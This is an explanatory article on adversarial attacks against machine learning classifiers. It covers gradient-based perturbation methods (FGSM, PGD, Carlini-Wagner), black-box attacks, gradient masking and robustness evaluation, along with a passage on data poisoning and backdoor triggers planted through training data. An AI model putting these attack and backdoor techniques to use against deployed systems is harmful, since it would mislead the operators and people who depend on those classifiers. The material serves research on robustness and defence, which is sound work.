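# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: how small changes to an input change what a model relies on

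## What is an adversarial attack, and how does it differ from changing the model?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph. An attacker changes the photograph's pixel values slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and the classifier assigns a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered randomly chosen photographs in this way until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled each of them an ostrich. They named such inputs "adversarial examples". The term now covers any input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would judge it the same as before.

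The model stays the same throughout the attack, so its failure can be described in two ways. The model may be malfunctioning on the altered picture, or it may be working as it always does on different evidence supplied by the attacker. Much of the research into why these attacks succeed bears on which description is right.

The earliest studies were about spam. Spammers had learned to get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took a filter that adds up a score for each word and calculated which changes would get a message past it with the least effort. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, count this among the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum. In 2013 two groups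 independently showed that nonlinear models, which some researchers had hoped would hold up better, could also be fooled. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, worked in computer security and attacked malware detectors. Szegedy's group was trying to interpret what neural networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label the network gave it. Biggio and Roli recount that the group expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

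### A classifier as a fixed function

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

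The network's layers turn an input into logits. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017, *BadNets*). During training, a loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the loss small over many labelled examples. It finds the adjustments from the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. After training, the developer normally freezes the weights, so the classifier is a fixed function that always produces the same logits for the same input.

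An attacker can use the same mathematics, but keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how the loss would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For Biggio and Roli, it was the key to attacking nonlinear models, because it shows which features matter most to a decision and in which direction to change them. A feature here is a pattern in the input that the model responds to and uses as evidence for a class.

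A linear classifier computes g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, so the gradient of g with respect to x is w. Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear detector that sorted PDF files into malicious and legitimate. Each feature counted how often a certain keyword occurred in the file's structure. Removing content from a PDF risks corrupting it, but adding content is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past the detector. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached a cap, and then moved on to the next most useful one.

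The attack most often added keywords that occur mainly in legitimate files, so the detector had learned something true about PDFs. It also computed its weighted sum correctly on the attacked files, but the attack had changed the counts that went into the sum. It is harder to say whether the same account fits a deep network attacked with an invisible change to a photograph, because nobody can read the network's features off a list.

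### Perturbations, budgets and access

The alteration is called the perturbation, written δ, so the attacked input is x + δ. The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that a test allows. A norm measures the size of δ so that it can be compared with ε. Two norms are common. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ.

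The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. A typical L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. If all 3,072 values move that far, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would permit this faint, even change, but it would also permit turning one black pixel completely white, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for what a person notices, and neither measures it directly. Some attacks don't use a norm. In a patch attack, for example, the attacker may change a small region of the image freely and visibly.

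A perturbation has to point in a particular direction to work, so its size alone doesn't explain its effect. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced small networks to 0% accuracy with perturbations that were typically about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right, because random noise almost never points in the right direction.

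Szegedy's group looked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen label. Biggio's group instead limited the size of δ and looked for the δ within that limit that makes the model most confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest successful change shows how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should assume an attacker who makes the largest change allowed. The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), works within a fixed limit, taking repeated small steps that raise the loss.

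An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". (Usage varies: Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific attacks, and use "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular samples or users.)

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Restricting attackers in this way gives limited protection. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target. When an adversarial example succeeds against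 a model it wasn't made for, this is called transfer. In the PDF experiments, attacks made using a substitute trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target detector, evaded the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a budget. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images but has a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. They also explain that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because nobody can try every δ within the budget and a stronger attack may exist.

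This has misled researchers. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear PDF malware detector and found that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They suspected that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient-based method designed for nonlinear models and showed that such detectors were vulnerable.

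### Attacking the input and attacking the model

Security researchers use the term "evasion" for an attack on the input of a trained model. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of machine learning across many separate data holders, notes that people sometimes confuse evasion with data poisoning, since both involve tampering with data. Unlike evasion, data poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, so training produces different weights than clean data would have. The resulting model may give wrong answers even on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

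A backdoor is a more selective way of changing the model. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs bearing a small mark, such as a yellow sticky note, and labeled as speed-limit signs. The detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it would have seen little wrong. But it classified stop signs bearing the mark as speed-limit signs. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to show the trigger to the model.

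Other researchers had already fooled sign classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs, without using a backdoor. They attacked normally trained networks, so they had to compute a pattern that would cause an error. A backdoor attacker can pick almost any mark, because the poisoned training makes the network respond to it. A yellow sticky note, for example, would most likely have no effect on a normally trained network. Both kinds of sticker can produce the same wrong answer, but testing them on a normally trained network can tell them apart.

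Someone can also change a model by editing its weights directly, without training. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of just two weights in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by 99.8%. In many of the networks they tested, flipping as many as 100,000 randomly chosen signs caused no consistent loss of accuracy. The critical weights tend to be in the early layers, in small filters that respond to edges. One flipped sign can stop such a filter from detecting edges, and every later layer then works from the faulty result. The edited model therefore malfunctions even on ordinary photographs.

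An adversarial input changes what the model receives, not the model itself. The weights are bit-for-bit identical before and after the attack, and the model gives the right answer again if the attacker removes δ. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", which treats the failure as an existing defect in the model. A competing explanation is that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

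The distinction matters for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this may make the model more stable around each input but still leave a backdoor undetected.

The distinction is clear for an ordinary classifier with frozen weights, but some newer systems blur it. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with models that receive a set of labelled examples with each question and use them to work out the answer. An attacker who tampers with the examples can change how the model classifies an unaltered question. Because the weights stay the same, this counts as an attack on the input, but it acts much like poisoning. Other models keep adjusting their weights to the inputs they receive in use, so an attack on the input can also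 change the model. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes how crafted inputs alone can give such a model backdoor-like behaviour, with no access to its training.

### Three meanings of "what a model attends to"

People often say that an attack changes what a model "pays attention to". They may mean the features the answer depends on, the regions a saliency map marks, or the attention weights inside a transformer.

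A model relies on a feature when its answer depends on that feature. We can test this by changing the feature, keeping the rest of the input the same, and checking whether the answer changes. In a linear classifier, the weights determine how much the model relies on each feature, and they are the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, so a perturbation can change which features the answer is most sensitive to without changing any weights.

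A saliency map is a picture that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It is computed after the model produces the output, and usually appears as a heat map laid over the photograph. The simplest version computes the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel and colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, weights the activations of one convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image) by the gradient of the chosen class score, which gives a coarser map of regions. Szegedy and colleagues mention methods of this kind as a way to find the parts of an image that led to a correct classification.

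A saliency map estimates what a model relies on, and it can mislead. The linear PDF detector's gradient is the same weight vector w for every file, so a gradient map would highlight /Linearized even in a file where that keyword never occurs. Multiplying each weight by the keyword's count gives a different map, in which an absent keyword scores zero. Both maps describe the same decision, but the gradient map shows how the score would change if the counts changed, while the multiplied map shows how much each keyword contributed to the score.

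Attention weights are part of a transformer's computation. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small square tiles in an image, and each layer updates every token by mixing in information from the others. An attention weight is the share of this information that one token takes from another. The layer computes a matching score for each pair of tokens, then uses a softmax to turn each token's scores into shares that add up to 1. If a token has matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three others, it draws on them in shares of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-50 have no such attention weights, though one can still draw saliency maps for them and test what they rely on.

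A large attention weight doesn't show that the model relies on a token either. The weight measures how much of one token's update comes from another at one point in the network, but not what information passes between them or whether later layers use it. For example, a token may draw 67% of its update from a tile of blue sky, and the label may stay the same when someone paints the sky grey. Information also spreads through the layers, so by the middle of the network the token that began as a tile of sky may carry some information from the whole picture. An attack can change a token's content while barely changing the weights, or change the weights without changing the label.

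## How is a small change that fools a model found?

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the change within a set size limit, because random changes rarely move the input in a useful direction.

### A worked example with three inputs

For example, a linear classifier might have three inputs, with weights 2, −3 and 1, and a constant of −0.2. It chooses class A if the score is above 0 and class B otherwise. The sigmoid function, the two-class version of the softmax, turns a score s into a probability for class A, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), which belongs to class A, the score is 0.3 and the probability is 0.574, so the classifier is right by a small margin.

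Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p when A is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the input is (p − 1) times the weights, or about (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43), so the loss rises when the first and third inputs go down and the second goes up. The attacker moves each input by the full 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The score is now −0.3, the probability of class A is 0.426, and the classifier outputs B.

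| | Weight | Input before | Contribution before | Input after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second input | −3 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Third input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |
| Score | | | 0.3 | | −0.3 |

The classifier uses the same weights before and after the change and computes its sum correctly both times, but the balance of evidence is different. The evidence for class A fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and the evidence against it from the second input grew from 1.2 to 1.5.

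The direction of the change matters here too. Of the eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.1, only two change the label.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the same recipe to deep networks and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

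where L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, +1 or −1, and discards the size. Under an L-infinity budget, moving one value doesn't use up any of the allowance for the others, so it pays to move every value by the full ε, even where the gradient is small. Computing the gradient takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

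The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with ε = 0.007 was added, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although it looked the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone, shown as an image, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

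FGSM treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line from the original input. For logistic regression, the kind of model in the worked example, this gives the most damaging perturbation possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits. (The effect of a perturbation also tends to grow with the number of input values, and an image has thousands.)

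### Many steps: projected gradient descent

In a deep network the loss is curved, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide even a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the budget by resetting any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value. It also keeps all values between 0 and 1. In the worked example, two steps of 0.06 would take the first input from 0.6 to 0.54 and then to 0.48, and the projection would reset it to 0.5. (Despite its name, this version of PGD climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

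In a linear model, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the direction of the steps never changes. In a deep network, the extra steps can make a large difference. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared one step with many on an ImageNet classifier, using randomly chosen target labels. A single step produced the target label for 2% of images, and repeated small steps did so for 99%. When any wrong label counted as success, both methods succeeded on every image.

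PGD can still stop at a local maximum, a point where every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so many different perturbations work about equally well. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was experimental, and they noted that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

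PGD is still the usual attack for experiments in 2026. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, for example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran it for 50 steps from each of five starting points, with a step size of ε/4. Attackers can also aim the search at a transformer's attention weights instead of the loss, or confine the changes to a visible patch.

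### Searching for the smallest change

An attacker can look for the smallest change that fools the model, as Szegedy's group did, instead of the most damaging change within a budget. In the worked example, moving every input by slightly more than 0.05 would have been enough, about half of what the attacker used.

For a deep network, Carlini and Wagner search for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

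The first term is the squared L2 length of the perturbation. The second is a penalty that is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target class, and zero otherwise. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the search repeatedly with different values of c, looking for the smallest that succeeds.

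Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the penalty, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst. The best versions used logits. Between an original image and an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, but the softmax keeps its probability close to zero for most of the way, after which it rises sharply. A penalty based on probability therefore has almost no gradient at the start and needs an enormous weight c to get the search moving. Once the probability starts to climb, that c is about a million times too large.

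With the logit-based penalty, the attack made the model assign the target label to every test image, usually with perturbations two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier L2 methods. A variant for the L-infinity norm could make a model assign any desired label to ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### When the gradient misleads

Multiplying all the weights and the constant in the worked example by 100 raises the score for the original input from 0.3 to 30. Every possible input keeps its label, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But its probability for class A is now so close to 1 that a computer storing it as a 32-bit number rounds it to 1. The factor p − 1 in the gradient is then zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. FGSM and PGD therefore leave the input unchanged, and an evaluator who looks only at the result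 would wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradient doesn't lead to them. Carlini and Wagner found it in defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one, dividing the logits by a constant such as 100 during training. After training, the network no longer divides the logits, so they are roughly 100 times larger than normal and most gradients round to zero. An attack based on the logits avoids this rounding, and it succeeded against the defended networks every time.

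Gradient masking can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some image classifiers for voting ballots were so confident after ordinary training, with no defence built in, that their gradients came out as zero. This made them look more robust than they were.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were unusable. Some cleaned up the image before classifying it, using an operation that has no useful gradient. Since cleaning changes the image very little, the attackers ran it as normal when classifying the image but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A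 third group passed the image through a long loop of computations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded, and the attackers rewrote the problem to bypass the loop. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, as developed by Mądry's group, was one of the two defences that didn't depend on unusable gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

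Athalye and colleagues also warn evaluators to be suspicious if one large step works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or if allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is at fault. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust, since that requires showing that no attack within the size limit can succeed.

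### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can find a change that fools a substitute model, then try it on the target. These transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct attacks on the target. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against direct attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones.

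If the target returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and observing how the score changes. Estimating a single gradient this way takes about 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Square Attack instead makes random changes to square blocks of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, so it doesn't need to estimate gradients.

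If the model returns only a label, most small changes to the input leave the output the same. The attacker can start from a picture that the model already labels differently from the original and gradually make it more like the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

Attacks that don't use the gradient are also useful to evaluators who have the model's weights, because gradient masking doesn't interfere with them.

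### Scoring a model with several attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks fools the model.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's by another gap between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 therefore doesn't change this loss, which removes the kind of masking found in defensive distillation. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth is Square Attack.

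Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models designed to resist attacks. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against PGD with the rescaled loss. Another kept 79.28% against FAB, 32.34% against the stronger of the two PGD versions and 20.44% against Square Attack. Square Attack lowered accuracy the most even though it uses the least information about the model, which is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered accuracy to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

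AutoAttack is still the standard for scoring in 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. A reduced test slightly overstates a model's robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports accuracies about 0.5% above the official ones after leaving out the FAB attack, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40 and testing on a quarter of the images. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

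Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack scores each model at a single budget. A model that is ahead at one value of ε can be behind at a larger one, and when they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. They propose measuring accuracy across the whole range of budgets, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Carlini and Wagner worked on the same problem, but their algorithm isn't among the seven used in the paper. With up to 12,000 passes through the network per image, combinations of the newer algorithms did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 test models under the L2 norm and on 10 of 13 under L-infinity. Scionis and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how close it has come to the worst case.

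## Why are such small changes enough?

A perturbation of 8/255 changes each pixel value only slightly, but it changes thousands of them at once. The attacker chooses the direction of each change, so the small effects can add up to a large change in the model's score. This doesn't explain why networks learn scores that such a faint change can reverse, and researchers have proposed several geometric explanations for that.

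### How small changes add up

When an attacker adds δ to the input of a linear classifier with weights w, the score changes by w·δ. The most damaging δ moves every value by the full ε, so it changes the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose that a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, one for each pixel value, that each weight has size 0.05, and that ε is 8/255. Changing one pixel value by ε changes the score by only 0.0016, but changing all of them by ε can change it by 4.8. In a two-class model, that is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 92% to 8%.

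If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.09. The aligned perturbation is about 55 (√3072) times as effective. The gap widens as inputs get larger, because the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of values and the random effect only with its square root. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that deep networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way.

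Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations in trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and found small adversarial perturbations for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images and counted the images whose label changed at least once. The share was only 0.17% when the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, 2.6% at up to five times the length, and 41% at up to ten times. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose inputs have 150,528 values, it was 2.5% even at ten times the length.

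These rates are low, but they would be even lower if the model's score were purely linear. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial one typically moves the input less than a fifth of the necessary distance in the adversarial direction, so 2,000 attempts would almost never succeed. Presumably, the boundaries between classes are curved, or there are other errors nearby. PGD's advantage over FGSM is another sign that networks aren't really linear.

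Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for an input near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given size crosses the boundary falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Random noise can therefore miss the weakness even when the boundary is close to the data. They also found that adding strong random noise to the training images did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

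### Tilted boundaries

In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that linear models need not be fragile. Whether a change of 4.8 in the score is large depends on how far apart the classes' scores are, and that distance can also grow with the number of inputs.

In the example above, suppose that typical images of the two classes differ by 0.2 in every pixel value, in the direction that raises the score. Their scores are then 30.7 apart. A boundary halfway between them is 15.4 from each, so a change of 4.8 doesn't reach it. If the images differ by only 0.02 per value, the scores are 3.1 apart and a change of 4.8 is more than enough to cross the boundary. With ten times as many inputs, the score differences and the change would all be ten times larger, so both outcomes would stay the same. In this example, the change crosses the boundary only if ε is more than half the difference between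 the classes in each value.

In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) credit Tanay and Griffin with finding conditions under which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to small adversarial changes. Tanay and Griffin attributed this vulnerability to boundary tilting, meaning that the decision boundary leans towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

For example, suppose a classifier takes two numbers as input. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always 0. A classifier that uses only the first number as its score is always right, and an attacker must change the input by 1 to reach its boundary. A second classifier that adds ten times the second number to the score gives every ordinary input the same score, so tests on ordinary data can't distinguish the two. But an attacker can reach the second classifier's boundary with a change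 of length about 0.1, almost all of it in the second number. Ordinary training wouldn't correct the weight on the second number, because its gradient is multiplied by a number that is always 0. The weight therefore keeps its starting value.

Photographs have many such directions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most fine pixel-by-pixel patterns hardly occur. Salvatore and colleagues measured how much the truck pictures in CIFAR-10 vary in each direction and found variances of less than one millionth in some directions.

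The tilted classifier also shows why it is hard to tell from geometry alone whether an attack exploits a defect or a real feature of the data. If the second input is always 0 in the training data, the classifier did not learn its weight of ten from that data, and the attack exploits a defect. If the second input is 0.01 for class A and −0.01 for class B, it identifies the class perfectly, and the attacker reverses real evidence (a non-robust feature). The boundary is almost equally close to the data in both cases.

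### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In 2018 several groups argued that the problem comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space, so no classifier could avoid it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the two classes are the points on two concentric spheres. If a classifier gets even a small share of the points on a high-dimensional sphere wrong, almost all the other points lie close to a misclassified one.

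The underlying principle is called concentration of measure. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so all possible images form a cube with 3,072 dimensions. If a region fills at least half of this cube, the share of the cube further than ε from the region, in L2 distance, is at most e^(−πε²), however many dimensions the cube has. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image an L2 distance of 1.74, and less than 0.01% of the cube is further than that from the region. Two random points in the cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so almost every point is very close to the region by comparison.

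Ali Shafahi and colleagues applied this to classifiers. If a classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, then the rest of the cube fills more than half, and almost every point in the cube is close to it. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it already or would mislabel it after a perturbation of length at most ε is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

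Here U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and adversarial examples would be almost certain at ε = 1.74. The result holds even for a perfect classifier.

Real images are spread unevenly through the cube. Cat photographs occupy a minute part of it, so their density there is enormous, and a large enough U makes the bound useless. Ambar Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

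Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real images meet Pal's condition. They used photos of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated images that the classifier had to sort by generator. They fitted a box around the images in each class, aligned it with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculated its volume. For the seed images at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n), where n is the number of values in the image. At 96 by 96 pixels it was about e^(−2.91n), so the images became more concentrated as n grew.

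With volumes this small, Shafahi's bound is uninformative about realistic attacks. For the seed pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, it becomes informative only when the perturbation changes pixel values by about half the brightness range on average. The volume estimates are rough because each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand original images, too few to fill a box with thousands of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Even so, the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the bound to be informative about realistic attacks.

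The classifiers still weren't robust, even though the theorem didn't require them to be vulnerable. The same researchers trained 192 networks on the three collections at four image sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, shrinking the same pictures so that the content stayed constant. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures from the smallest images to the largest.

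Whether this makes large images easier to attack depends on how the perturbation is measured. A 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one, so the total L2 length of the perturbation increased, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for AI-generated pictures. Simply enlarging the low-resolution perturbation would have made it about six times as long, so the finer detail in the larger images did help attackers. But the perturbations didn't stay at a fixed length as they would in Shafahi's evenly filled cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

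They also extended the theory to targeted attacks. If the target label fills a tenth of the cube, reaching it from almost anywhere takes only about 0.9 more L2 length than reaching a region that fills half the cube, whatever the number of dimensions. For a label that fills a thousandth, the extra length is about 1.5. This proof relies on the same unrealistic assumption about density. In the experiments, though, targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the absolute difference shrank as images got larger. That fits with how easily Szegedy's group got arbitrary photographs classified as ostriches.

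### Feature compression

If a robust classifier is possible in principle, the flaw must be in the networks themselves. One proposal is that they discard too much of the input. Yi and colleagues note that a classifier reduces a large input to a few numbers. A digit classifier, for example, turns 784 pixel values into ten logits. Two images may differ in hundreds of ways, but if the network's decision depends on only a few of them, an attacker has to change only those few.

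In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a comparison with an optimal classifier. They take the optimal classifier to be one that gives each input the label of the nearest known example. To fool this classifier, an attacker has to move an image at least halfway towards an example of another class.

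Now take a network and two images, x₁ and x₂, from different classes. The gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits gives the direction in which the network's preference changes fastest. Let θ be the angle between this gradient and the line from x₁ to x₂. If the gradient stays roughly constant, moving along the line changes the preference only to the extent that the line points along the gradient, which is a fraction cos θ of its length. An attacker who moves straight along the gradient gets the same change over a distance of

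|cos θ| · ‖x₂ − x₁‖.

For example, if the images are 20 apart and cos θ is 0.1, the nearest-example classifier tolerates a change of up to 10, but a network with its boundary at the midpoint tolerates a change of only 1. In d dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. This gives the main result, that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the optimal classifier's, or about 1/55 for 3,072 dimensions.

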